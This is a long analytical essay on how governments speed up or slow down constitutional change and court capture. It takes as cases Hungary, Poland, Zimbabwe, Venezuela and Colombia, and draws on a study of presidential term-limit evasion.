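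Four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, had reached or passed the age limit, and their terms ended on 1 September. Csaba Hende was below the age limit, but the amendment also barred anyone who had served twelve years in parliament from standing again. Windisch (2026) explains in *Hende Csaba sem maradhat tovább alkotmánybíró* that an existing law requires constitutional judges to be eligible for parliament, so Hende lost his seat on the court in July. The term of another judge, Ágnes Czine, was due to end normally on 15 November.

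On 27 July parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to Hende's seat. On 15 September it elected five more judges by 137 votes to 6, four to start at once and one to replace Czine. The law gave parliament sixty days to fill the four seats (infoGyőr, 2026), and it took two weeks. The search for judges fitted within the summer, so it was evidently not what delayed the government.

Each early departure saved Tisza about 0.8 years compared with the old calendar, so the amendment saved it roughly four years. Tisza still did not have a majority on the court. From 15 November, it had chosen six of the 15 judges, and the other nine dated from the Fidesz years, as Népszava had pointed out before the September vote. The four judges whom LMP also supported in 2016 have twelve-year terms, so their seats fall vacant in 2028. Unless parliament changes the rules again or more judges leave early,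 Tisza will have to wait until then for the two more seats it needs.

Counting seats may be misleading here, though. The amendment returned the choice of the court's president to the judges, and on 2 November they elected Sonnevend by secret ballot for a three-year term, according to infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026). Tisza had chosen only five of the 15 judges by then, so some of the Fidesz-era judges very likely voted for him. Judges chosen by one party do not always stay loyal after it loses power, so a court can be repaired faster than the formula suggests.

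Whether Tisza should have ended terms early is disputed. Human Rights Watch accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected that the public had only five days to comment. It also compared the age limit with Fidesz's 2011 reform. Gizińska warns that any future government with a constitutional majority could use the removal of senior officials as a precedent.

Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, argue that the age limit removed too few judges. They are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. They too criticize the rushed procedure, but they think parliament should have ended the terms of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement, because they see the lack of such involvement as the actual defect. They take their conditions for early removal from the Venice Commission,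 the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Removal must be clearly justified and proportionate, follow broad consultation, and come with an independent way of choosing successors.

Tisza did not meet the last condition. It left Fidesz's nomination rules in place and chose all six new judges alone. Népszava reports that few observers doubt the six are qualified. But the next party with two thirds of the seats will have the same power. The age limit is a poor proxy for partisanship, since it spared most of the judges whom Fidesz had selected. Its advantage, which Fidesz's reform shared, is that it is a general rule with an ordinary purpose.

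Poland's repair has followed the calendar more closely and gone worse. PiS lost its parliamentary majority in 2023, but Donald Tusk's centrist government could not amend the constitution and had to wait for terms to end. The judges PiS had seated between 2015 and 2017 were due to leave between late 2024 and 2026, so the vacancies were clustered. By October 2026 the current parliament had elected eight judges, which would be a majority of the Tribunal.

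Five of the eight had not been allowed to hear cases, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Oświadczenie ośmiorga sędziów TK pod lupą rzecznika dyscyplinarnego* (2026). President Karol Nawrocki, an opponent of the government, had refused to receive the oaths of newly elected judges, much as Duda did in 2015. Nawrocki has also asked for evidence of the legal experience of one judge, Maciej Berek. Berek, a former minister in Tusk's government, was due to start his term on 19 September but still had no date for an oath two weeks later, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026).

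*The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the oath as largely ceremonial. Because Nawrocki would not take part in it, the new majority did not gain control when the old judges' terms ended. On 30 October, amid protests and riots outside the building, a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended its president and vice-president for 30 days for obstructing its work.

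## Legislative sessions and amendment procedures: how fast a majority can change the law

Most ways to get around judges' terms, such as adding seats to a court or lowering a retirement age, start with a change in the law. How fast a government can take over a court therefore depends partly on how fast it can pass ordinary laws and, where the constitution protects the court, how fast it can amend the constitution.

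### Ordinary laws

In a typical parliament, a ministry drafts a bill and publishes it for comment. A minister introduces it at the first reading, members debate its principles at the second, a committee goes through it clause by clause, and the whole chamber takes a final vote at the third. The bill then goes through similar stages in the second chamber, if there is one, and the head of state signs it. All of this has to happen while the legislature is in session.

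A majority can shorten or skip almost every stage of lawmaking. It can call an extraordinary session during a recess, declare a bill urgent, cut speaking time or hold two readings on one day. The rules that prevent this are usually the chamber's own standing orders, which a majority can often vote to suspend. Public consultation can take longer than the debate, but in Hungary, for example, only ministers must consult the public, so a government can avoid consultation by having a friendly legislator introduce the bill.

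Hungary also has some of the best data on how fast laws pass. *The Instrumentalization of Parliamentary Legislation and its Possible Remedies*, a study of lawmaking under Fidesz, gives the average time from a bill's introduction to its final vote.

| Parliamentary term | Average passage (days) | Laws adopted in under ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 76 | 6 |
| 2002–2006 | 50 | 35 |
| 2006–2010 | 50 | 37 |
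| 2010–2014 | 34 | 104 |

Parliament adopted 859 laws in the last of these terms, compared with 400 to 600 in earlier ones, and about one in eight took less than ten days. The largest drop in the average time to pass a law came after 2002, under Socialist-led governments, so Fidesz did not cause all of the acceleration. The change in 2010 looks sharper in *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012* (Czibik and Tóth 2014), which measures up to the date a law is published and divides the period by prime minister. By that measure, laws took an average of 41 days in Orbán's first years back in office, down from 84 under the previous government.

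Legislators from the governing parties introduced 31 percent of the laws adopted between 2010 and 2014. Experts working for the cabinet, the party or law firms drafted most of the successful bills, and ministers and other prominent members introduced them as ordinary legislators. The averages understate the time saved because they count only the time after a bill reaches parliament and leave out the consultation that these bills avoided.

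The statistics also miss last-minute changes. One bill originally amended a single paragraph of the law on legislators' pay. Four months later, on the day before the final vote, a committee added twelve pages of changes to energy laws. This counts as a slow bill, although parliament had one day to read most of it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) found that a parliamentary committee was still regularly making substantial last-minute amendments.

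Fidesz's fast lawmaking led to mistakes. Between a quarter and a third of the laws adopted in 2011, depending on the count, needed amending within a year. Parliament amended 18 of the laws it adopted in December 2011 before the month was over. Fidesz had saved time partly by leaving work undone, so better drafting tools might have reduced its mistakes rather than sped up its lawmaking.

In Poland, PiS passed some of its most contested court bills even faster than Hungary's average. PiS legislators introduced a bill to change the Constitutional Tribunal's procedures on 15 December 2015, and President Duda signed it on 28 December. A 2017 bill that would have retired most of the Supreme Court passed both chambers in ten days, but Duda vetoed it after large protests. Both were formally private members' bills.

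PiS lost its majority in the Senate in 2019. The Polish Senate cannot veto a bill, but it can hold one for thirty days. According to Rogers and Bisarya's *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, the opposition used this time to get opinions from the Venice Commission and mobilize the public. A bill to discipline judges who questioned other judges' appointments was introduced on 12 December 2019. The lower house overrode the Senate, and the law took effect after Duda signed it on 4 February 2020. The bill took 54 days from introduction to signature, compared with 13 for the 2015 law.

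Even 54 days is much shorter than the 4.8 years a Polish government would ordinarily wait for a majority on the Tribunal. Ordinary lawmaking accounts for little of the waiting time in an episode of erosion. The legislative calendar matters mainly because a government that can pass a law in two weeks can quickly change other, longer calendars.

### Decree powers and an improperly called session

A legislature can also hand its powers to the president. In Venezuela, an enabling law lets the president issue decrees with the force of law for a fixed period. The National Assembly gave Hugo Chávez this power for one year in November 2000. In November 2001, just before it expired, he issued 49 decree-laws on subjects including land, oil and fishing, none of which went through the stages of an ordinary bill.

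Chávez could have issued each decree as soon as it was ready, so no legal date delayed him. Drafting 49 laws may have taken most of the year, or he may have preferred to announce them together, leaving opponents little time to respond. They still responded with a general strike in December.

Enabling laws can also let a majority act beyond its own term. The election of September 2010 left Chávez's party and its allies with 98 of 165 seats, one short of the three fifths needed for an enabling law. In December, before the new assembly was due to meet in January, the outgoing assembly gave Chávez decree powers for another 18 months.

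In Colombia, a mistake over a legislative session helped stop a president from seeking a third term. Supporters of Álvaro Uribe wanted a referendum that would let him run again in 2010. The lower house voted on the referendum bill in December 2008, in an extraordinary session called just as the ordinary one ended. The session opened before the government had published the decree that called it.

The Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law in February 2010 by seven votes to two, citing the session among several defects. Supporters had also broken campaign spending limits, and Congress had changed the question that citizens had signed. More fundamentally, the court held that a third term would replace basic elements of the constitution, which an amendment may not do. Uribe accepted the ruling.

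The government could have met the publication rule with a few hours' more care. The rule mattered because judges were willing to enforce it and the presidential election was due in May, too soon for Uribe's supporters to start again. Hungary's Constitutional Court, by contrast, was usually lenient. It ruled against last-minute amendments in an early decision, but it refused to review whether the government had consulted anyone before introducing a bill.

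Delay had hurt Uribe before. Rogers and Bisarya, drawing on the political scientist Laura Gamboa, recount that opponents slowed an earlier package of reforms that also needed a referendum. Public support fell from 81 percent in July 2002 to 46 percent by the following January. The delay may not have caused the fall, since enthusiasm for a new president often fades, but it meant that the vote came after support had dropped. The opposition had no formal right to slow the bills, so it exploited loopholes and engineered procedural irregularities, much as governing parties do to speed bills up.

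### Time rules for constitutional change

Most constitutions require a supermajority for amendments. Many also require that a minimum period pass or an event occur between an amendment's proposal and its adoption.

| Time rule | Example | Minimum wait if the government already has the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Zimbabwe, before parliament may consider the bill | 90 days |
| Two votes separated by an interval | Italy, in each chamber | 3 months |
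| Approval by two successive legislatures | Sweden and the Netherlands | Until after the next election |
| Referendum | Ireland, for every amendment | Weeks or months |

A notice period or an interval only postpones the final vote, which a government with a secure majority can still expect to win. The other two rules involve voters, who may reject the change. The wait for a second legislature can last four years if the government holds the first vote just after an election, or a few months if it holds it just before one. A prime minister who can call an early election can shorten the wait.

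Scholars disagree about whether difficult procedures make amendments rarer. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that formal rules predicted poorly how often countries amend their constitutions. A country's amendment culture, measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, was a better predictor. George Tsebelis replied in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022) that earlier studies had measured the difficulty of amendment badly. Using a new index based on the number of bodies that must approve an amendment and the majorities they need, he found that democracies with more rigid constitutions do amend them less. Rigid constitutions seldom change, but flexible ones may change often or hardly at all.

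The two findings can both be true, because a hard procedure can limit the number of amendments while political habits can determine how close a country comes to that limit. Hungary kept the same two-thirds rule from 1990. A Socialist-liberal coalition held more than two thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998, but instead of writing a constitution alone, it adopted a rule that four fifths of parliament had to approve the procedure for drafting one. Fidesz had a similar majority in 2010 and showed no such restraint. However, both studies count amendments rather than measure how long a determined government needs to pass one.

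*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines whether presidents' compliance with term limits depends on a narrower rule, how the two chambers vote on amendments. It uses a new dataset on amendment votes in countries that became democracies since the 1970s. Some constitutions require a majority in each chamber, while others count both chambers together. The difference could matter in a country like Zimbabwe, where an amendment needs two thirds of each chamber, or 187 of 280 votes in the National Assembly and 54 of 80 in the Senate. If the chambers voted together, 240 votes would be enough, so a president with 216 supporters in the Assembly would need 24 senators instead of 54.

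### Zimbabwe in 2026

Zimbabwean President Emmerson Mnangagwa's second and final five-year term was due to end in 2028. In October 2024 his party, ZANU-PF, resolved to keep him in office until 2030. The resulting bill lengthened presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven, including for current office-holders, and had parliament rather than voters elect future presidents. Zimbabwe was not a healthy democracy beforehand, so the case is better evidence about amendment rules than about how erosion begins.

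Cabinet approved the bill on 10 February 2026, according to Equity Axis' *Zimbabwe gazettes bill to extend presidential term to seven years* (2026). The speaker published it in the official gazette six days later, which started the 90-day notice period.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 16 February to 17 May | 90 |
| Gap before the minister tabled the bill | 17 May to 2 June | 16 |
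| First vote in the National Assembly, 216 to 42 | 2 to 18 June | 16 |
| Vote in the Senate, 75 to 4 | 18 to 24 June | 6 |
| Second vote in the Assembly, 226 to 41, to accept the Senate's changes | 24 to 30 June | 6 |
| Mnangagwa signs | 30 June to 7 July | 7 |

The whole process took 141 days, and the notice period made up almost two thirds of it. The gap after the notice period was only 16 days, so the notice rule probably did delay the bill. The work of processing public comments may explain part of that gap. Parliament accepted written comments until 18 May and received more than half a million, and a joint committee then had to report on them. Software that summarized them overnight could have saved 16 days at most.

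The calendar looks much less important, though, when the process is measured from the party's resolution, because the notice period accounts for about three of the twenty months between the resolution and Mnangagwa's signature. Almost 16 months passed before the bill was gazetted, and no rule required that wait. The party already had two thirds of the Assembly after by-elections in early 2024. Its factions disagreed over who should succeed Mnangagwa, which may have mattered more than any procedure, and he had little reason to hurry because his term ran to 2028.

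The majority moved quickly once the bill was before parliament. Opposition legislators kept the Assembly sitting past midnight on 16 June to stop the minister from closing the debate, according to The Zimbabwean's *MPs sit past midnight as opposition resists constitutional bill stampede* (2026). With 54 speakers still waiting, the deputy speaker cut speaking time from twenty minutes to ten. Two days later the Assembly adopted the committee's amendments and immediately took the third reading. The Senate suspended its usual closing time on 23 June and passed the bill the next day. Still, the justice minister, Ziyambi Ziyambi, pointed out that 182 members had spoken in the Assembly, a record for a constitutional amendment, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026).

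Opponents could make little use of the ninety days of notice to organize. Parliament held its public hearings over four days. Before they began, Amnesty International (2026) warned that intimidation could create a climate of fear. The official record of the Parliament of Zimbabwe (2026) lists 470,117 written submissions sent directly to parliament, of which 1,077 opposed the bill. The opposition regularly wins a large share of the vote in Zimbabwe, so a result of 99.8 percent in favor is weak evidence of public opinion.

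### The missing referendum

Zimbabwe's government waited 90 days before tabling the bill, but it held no referendum. Under Section 328 of the constitution, which also sets the notice period, an amendment to a "term-limit provision" that lets someone hold an office for longer does not apply to anyone who held that office before the amendment. Parliament can remove this rule only with a referendum. The constitutional scholar Markus Böckenförde explains in *The No-Benefit-Rule's Struggle for Survival* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that extending Mnangagwa's time in office therefore required two successive amendments, the first to remove the rule, with a referendum, and the second to lengthen the term.

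The bill lengthened the term and, in the same text, applied the change to the sitting president "notwithstanding" the protection in section 328. Nyathi (2026), in *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*, argues that this amounts to amending the section without changing its words, and Böckenförde calls it a constitutional coup.

Ziyambi presented the government's case to the Senate on 23 June. He argued that a term limit restricts how many terms one person may serve, and that the bill kept the limit of two. It changed only the length of a term, which he said belongs to the office rather than to its holder. He also said that the word "notwithstanding" merely removed doubt, and that the Constitutional Court had accepted the same wording after parliament raised the retirement age of senior judges in 2021. He concluded that the bill needed no referendum because it did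 not expressly amend section 328, the bill of rights or the chapter on land.

The 2021 ruling gives this argument some legal support, but the constitution's text supports the critics. Section 328 defines a term-limit provision as one that "limits the length of time that a person may hold" a public office, and a five-year term does that. In the 2021 case, the court also listed the clause on the length of the presidential term among its examples of term-limit provisions. Ziyambi dismissed this as a passing remark with no binding force.

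The lawful route would have taken about a year if each of the two amendments had taken 141 days and the referendum had followed within the three months that the constitution allows. Mnangagwa would still have had his extension well before his term ended in 2028, so he did not need the perhaps eight months that the bypass saved. Its purpose was probably to spare him a referendum that he might have lost.

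The government may also have cut short the notice period for part of the bill. The constitution requires parliament to publish the precise terms of an amendment 90 days in advance, but the bill grew from 22 clauses to 25 in the Assembly. Vhurande Mahlupeko, an opposition party member, argues in a court challenge that parliament changed nine sections of the constitution that the published bill had not mentioned, according to The Zimbabwean's *Man launches fresh Constitutional Court bid to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (2026). One of the changes removed the cap on the number of Constitutional Court judges. The government answers that a memorandum published with the bill left room for additions. If the court accepts this, a future government could publish a modest bill, wait 90 days and then add whatever it likes, much as Fidesz did with ordinary laws.

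The courts have been slower than parliament. In June the Constitutional Court refused to hear a challenge by the former legislator Prince Dubeko Sibanda because it came too early (Munyoro, *CAB3 lawsuits crumble*, 2026). Opponents filed new challenges after Mnangagwa signed the bill. The court heard one on 2 November and two more, brought by Mahlupeko and Sibanda, on 18 November, and reserved judgment in all three. On 25 November it postponed another two (The Zimbabwean, *Constitutional Court postpones MDC, war veterans' CAB3 challenges*, 2026). By then, 141 days had passed since the signing, as long as the amendment had taken.

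Lovemore Madhuku, the lawyer for Mahlupeko and Sibanda, told reporters that at the hearings parliament's side no longer denied what section 328 required and instead argued that the word "notwithstanding" had overridden it, allAfrica reports. In June, Ziyambi had assured the Senate that the word overrode nothing. Madhuku is describing his opponents' argument, but if he is right, the government has conceded much of what its critics alleged.

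### Replacing the whole constitution

A government that cannot amend the constitution may be able to replace it. When Chávez became president of Venezuela on 2 February 1999, his allies held only about a third of the seats in Congress, which had a central role in every amendment under the 1961 constitution. That constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new constitution. But two weeks before Chávez took office, the Supreme Court had ruled that voters could be asked in a referendum whether they wanted such an assembly.

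Chávez called the referendum on his first day in office. Voters approved the assembly in April and elected its members in July, under rules that gave his allies more than 90 percent of the seats for well under 70 percent of the vote. The assembly soon claimed power over the courts and Congress. It finished drafting a new constitution in November, and voters approved it on 15 December, less than eleven months after Chávez took office.

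To follow the amendment procedure, Chávez would have had to wait for a friendlier Congress, and the next regular congressional election was almost five years away. He bypassed the procedure and instead held three national votes, all of which he won while he was still very popular. Mnangagwa avoided a referendum in 2026, but the referendum requirement helped Chávez in 1999 because it gives little protection against a leader at the height of popularity.

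Hungary's old constitution let two thirds of a single chamber change anything in it, without a constituent assembly, notice period, second vote or referendum. The only obstacle for Fidesz was a four-fifths rule from the 1990s, but an ordinary two-thirds vote could repeal that rule, and Fidesz did so in July 2010. Its legislators introduced the new constitution on 14 March 2011, and parliament adopted it 35 days later, on 18 April, by 262 votes to 44. That was about the average time for any Hungarian law in that period.

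The procedure was lawful, and the supermajority rule slowed Fidesz only after it lost its supermajority. That happened through by-elections in February 2015, after which the party could no longer amend the constitution alone, as Ágh, Dieringer and Bönker (2016) note in *Hungary Report*. In November 2016 an amendment on the settlement of migrants failed by two votes. Fidesz regained two thirds of the seats at the April 2018 election and passed a similar amendment that June. The missing votes had delayed it by 19 months, far longer than Zimbabwe's notice period delayed Mnangagwa.

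### The case for more delay rules

Rogers and Bisarya want more time rules in constitutions, but only for what they call the democratic core: elections, courts, basic rights and oversight of the government. They argue that a majority that has won one election should not be able to change the rules of political competition before voters have judged it under the old ones. They also worry about how fast a government can pass laws before it faces an election. In Slovakia, more than 72 percent of the bills passed in the first 100 days of the term Robert Fico began in 2023 went through fast-track procedures, including one that abolished the special prosecutor's office.

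Delays that opponents can trigger when needed may be better than slowing every change to the law. Voters get frustrated when a government cannot deliver what it promised, and their frustration helps leaders who promise to sweep obstacles away. If amendment becomes too hard, a leader may also replace the whole constitution, as Chávez did. In Sweden, as few as ten members of parliament can force a twelve-month pause on certain bills that limit fundamental rights, although five sixths of those voting can override them.

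Zimbabwe and Hungary suggest that notice periods alone would achieve little. A government that already has the votes can start the notice period early and do other work while it waits. In Zimbabwe, the notice period used up three months of Mnangagwa's margin of more than two years. A delay is more dangerous to an incumbent when a deadline follows soon after it, as Uribe found, or when opponents can use the time freely.

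Requiring approval by two successive legislatures is a much stronger rule because an election falls between the two votes. If Hungary had had this rule in 2010, Fidesz could not have enlarged the Constitutional Court or adopted its new constitution before the election of April 2014. It might still have done so afterward, because it kept its two-thirds majority in that election with 600,000 fewer votes than in 2010, under an electoral system it had rewritten in the meantime. The rule would have worked better if the constitution had also protected the electoral system, as Rogers and Bisarya recommend.

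Zimbabwe's bar on amendments that benefit sitting office-holders removes the motive for an amendment but doesn't slow it down. Liberia has had a similar rule for 40 years, and Böckenförde reports that it has held. The strength of Zimbabwe's rule now depends on the Constitutional Court. If the judges accept the word "notwithstanding" as a way around it, drafters in other countries will have little reason to copy it.

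All these rules would also slow down efforts to repair a democracy. Magyar's government passed its 2026 amendment on Hungary's constitutional judges three weeks after publishing it. A 90-day notice period would have moved the vote from mid-July to late September, a modest delay that would have answered some of the complaints about rushed consultation. A two-legislature rule would have made the government wait until after the next election, due in 2030. Rogers and Bisarya suggest an exception that would let an amendment pass at once if a set share of the opposition agreed. In Hungary, this would have required support from Fidesz, the largest opposition party, to undo changes Fidesz itself had made.

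## Election cycles and term limits

Elections can slow or speed up erosion, even in countries where no amendment has to wait for one. They can slow it when the incumbent must first win the majority needed for the next step, as Fidesz did in April 2018 when it regained its two-thirds majority. They can speed it up when the incumbent might lose and so has a deadline to act. A term limit sets such a deadline even for a popular incumbent.

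An election often forces an incumbent to wait for some changes and gives it a reason to hurry others. The government of the imaginary republic must wait until year four for a chance to win a two-thirds majority. But it may also lose that election, so it has good reason to finish whatever an ordinary majority can do, such as enlarging the court, before then. In the United States, the midterm elections create a similar deadline halfway through a president's term.

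Steps that require an election victory should cluster just after elections, while steps that a government must finish before it might lose power should cluster just before them. Both patterns occur. In Hungary, Fidesz changed how constitutional judges were nominated soon after it won the 2010 election. In Poland, the outgoing majority filled five Constitutional Tribunal seats shortly before it lost the 2015 election.

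Each re-election also adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that terms last four years and an incumbent has an 80 percent chance of winning any one election. A three-year plan needs no re-election, but a ten-year plan needs two, and the chance of winning both is 64 percent. Fidesz needed three re-elections to govern for sixteen years, which would happen about half the time at these odds. In practice the odds would change, because an incumbent who rewrites the electoral rules early is more likely to win later elections.

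### Turkey's one-year rule

An incumbent who fears defeat would prefer to change the electoral rules late, once polls show which changes would help. Article 67 of Turkey's constitution is meant to prevent this by making changes to electoral laws inapplicable to elections held within a year after the changes take effect.

Turkey's parliament passed a new electoral law on 31 March 2022, and it came into force on 6 April. The law lowered the share of the vote that a party needs to enter parliament from 10 percent to 7. It also allocated seats by each party's own votes instead of first pooling an alliance's votes, which hurt small parties, including several in the opposition alliance. The new rules could first be used a year after the law came into force. The next elections were due in June 2023, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan brought them forward to 14 May, a little over five weeks after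 that date.

Because the margin was so small, the one-year rule probably determined when parliament voted. The rule did not stop the change, but it constrained the government. Any election before April 2023 would have taken place under the old rules, and the government had to choose the new ones before it knew what the campaign would look like. It could not have foreseen, for example, the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey.

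A similar rule would have had less effect in Hungary. Its parliament redrew many constituencies in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The election was in April 2026, so the new boundaries would easily have met a one-year rule.

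### How often presidents try to outstay their terms

Term limits are the best-studied deadline. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked for every case since 2000 in which a president's last permitted term was due to end, and found 234 in 106 countries. A president who gets past one limit and later reaches another counts twice, as Colombia's Álvaro Uribe does for 2006 and 2010.

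An attempt to stay in office counted if the president took a formal step, such as starting a constitutional amendment or going to court. Less formal efforts counted if the president did something concrete and it caused serious unrest. Jokes and passing remarks did not count, and terms that had not expired by August 2018 were left out. By these criteria there were 60 attempts, and 40 of them succeeded.

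| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Summaries of the study differ on whether a quarter or a third of presidents tried to stay in office, because they use different denominators. There were 60 attempts across 234 term expiry dates, or 26 percent. Six of the 60 were meant to benefit a past or future president, and without them the share is 23 percent. Versteeg and colleagues put the share at a third or more, but they count only incumbents who reached the end of their prescribed term. The figures would be consistent if about 50 of the 234 had left office earlier, for example through death or a coup, leaving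 about 180. In the study, excluding the world's strongest democracies raises the share to about half. A quarter is the safest figure to quote because it follows directly from the published counts.

In *Comparative Continuismo*, McKie finds a similar share in a different sample. It covers 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms after countries began readopting term limits in the late twentieth century. Thirty percent of them tried to get around the limit. The best predictor of the outcome was how competitive elections had been over time. Presidents abolished limits where elections had been least competitive, and failed or never tried where elections had been most competitive.

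In the Freedom House report *Overstaying Their Welcome*, Grothe and Vaughan (2026) find at least 36 countries where the current head of state has changed term-limit rules or benefited from such a change. Freedom House rates more than 85 percent of these countries Not Free and the rest Partly Free. Grothe and Vaughan infer that democratic institutions tend to protect against evasion of term limits.

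Their figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It leaves out presidents who tried and failed, and presidents who have stayed for decades have often helped make their countries unfree. Today's rating is also poor evidence of how these leaders came to power. Leaders who first came to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts in the study by Versteeg and colleagues.

### Why attempts fail

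The success rates in the table do not show which method works best, because presidents choose the method that suits their strength. All sixteen presidents who tried to amend the constitution to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for only one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents ask for the most.

None of the 60 ignored the constitution outright. A term limit is an unusually clear rule because anyone can check it by counting years, so opponents can easily rally people against a breach. Even China's government, which routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech, amended the constitution before Xi Jinping stayed past ten years.

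Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. In Paraguay, which allows a single five-year term, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in both chambers in 2017, and two former presidents who wanted to run again supported the amendment. After the Senate approved it, protesters set fire to the Congress building, and Cartes gave up within weeks. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had been in power for 27 years when he sought another extension in 2014. Tens of thousands of people protested, a crowd burned down parliament, and the army made him resign. An amendment campaign helps unite a divided opposition because it gives parties, churches and unions the same thing to oppose at the same time.

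In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against his plan for a third term. A court stopped only one amendment, in Colombia, where it ruled against Uribe in 2010. Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he replaced the judges, governed by decree and held his referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him in February 2010.

Courts have more often helped presidents to stay, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Burundi's constitution allowed a president two terms by popular vote. In 2015, its Constitutional Court accepted that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count, because parliament had elected him. Bolivia's constitutional tribunal held in 2017 that the constitution's drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and had accepted limits only as a compromise. More recently, judges in El Salvador allowed Nayib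 Bukele to run for re-election.

Attempts to install a loyal successor failed in four of six cases. Vladimir Putin succeeded in 2008, serving as prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev before returning as president in 2012. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi passed over senior members of the ruling party and chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta. Those members defected to the opposition, which won the election.

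### How early presidents act

If term limits work as deadlines, presidents should try to change them before their last permitted term ends. The amendment campaigns that Versteeg and colleagues describe show how far ahead of that deadline some presidents acted.

| President | Limit due | Change adopted or defeated | Approximate margin (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 2023 | 2018 | 5 | Adopted |
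| Emomali Rahmon, Tajikistan | 2020 | 2016 | 4 | Adopted |
| Emomali Rahmon, Tajikistan | 2006 | 2003 | 3 | Adopted |
| Paul Biya, Cameroon | 2011 | 2008 | 3 | Adopted |
| Paul Kagame, Rwanda | 2017 | 2015 | 2 | Adopted |
| Horacio Cartes, Paraguay | 2018 | 2017 | 1 | Defeated |
| Blaise Compaoré, Burkina Faso | 2015 | 2014 | 1 | Defeated |
| Álvaro Uribe, Colombia | 2010 | 2010 | Under 1 | Defeated |

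The campaigns that succeeded left the most time before the president's term ended. This may be because an early start leaves room to recover from a setback. But a president who firmly controls the legislature can also choose when to act, while a weaker one may spend years collecting votes. This pattern comes from a few well-documented cases, and others do not fit it. Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, made his first attempt almost two years before his term ended and still failed by three votes.

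Term limits did little to slow the presidents who succeeded in getting around them. These presidents secured the change they needed years before the deadline, as Emmerson Mnangagwa did in Zimbabwe. A shortage of time mattered only to presidents who were already struggling to get the change through. A court can still help such a president shortly before an election, as Burundi's did in May 2015 when it ruled that Pierre Nkurunziza could run again, about two months before the vote.

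### Why few incumbents postpone elections

An incumbent facing a deadline could also delay the election. Only three of the 60 attempts relied mainly on this tactic, in Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo. All three worked, so it may seem odd that so few presidents try it.

Versteeg and colleagues point out that delaying an election requires a credible excuse, which usually means real instability, and few presidents want that. The excuse also becomes less credible over time, so a delay seldom extends a presidency by more than a couple of years, while a constitutional amendment can add at least one full term. Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos was the exception. His last term was due to end in 2002, just as a long civil war finished, but he stayed in office until new elections in 2012 by repeatedly arguing that the country needed more time to prepare.

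Postponing an election can also leave an incumbent exposed. Grothe and Vaughan describe how a Supreme Court ruling let President Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau delay the November 2024 election by a year. The ruling also moved the end of his mandate from February to September 2025. The army deposed him during the delayed election.

In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to delay the 2024 presidential election and mostly failed. The vote was due on 25 February. Sall was not a candidate, and his term ended on 2 April. On 3 February he called off the vote, citing a dispute over how the Constitutional Council had vetted the candidates. Two days later parliament moved the election to 15 December and let Sall stay until his successor took office.

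The Council annulled the delay on 15 February, holding that parliament could not lengthen a president's term. Voters elected an opposition candidate, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, in the first round on 24 March. Grothe and Vaughan also credit strong opposition from civil society.

Sall still got a delay of four weeks, because the Council ruled only ten days before the original date. The end of his term was harder to move than the election, since it gave the judges a fixed date by which a successor had to be ready. The case also shows that courts can sometimes enforce a deadline, which the record up to 2018 gave little reason to expect.

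### Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026

In Poland and Hungary, elections took place on schedule and removed governments that had been eroding democracy. Poland voted on 15 October 2023, at the end of a normal four-year term. The governing party, PiS, came first with 35 percent of the vote but won only 194 of the 460 seats, while three opposition groups together won 248. President Duda first asked the PiS prime minister to form a new government, although the party had no majority, so Donald Tusk did not take office until 13 December.

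Fidesz had far more control than PiS over the conditions of its election on 12 April 2026. Hispán explains that Fidesz's two-thirds majorities chose the heads of the bodies that supervise prosecutions, public spending and the media. They also elected seven members of the National Election Commission for terms that run until September 2031. Parties outside parliament, which then included Tisza, could send delegates to the commission, but a 2022 amendment had taken away those delegates' votes, according to ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026), a preliminary statement by international observers.

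Tisza won anyway, with 53.2 percent of the vote to 38.6 percent for Fidesz, on a record turnout of almost 80 percent. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives the final result as 141 of 199 seats for Tisza and 52 for Fidesz. A strictly proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

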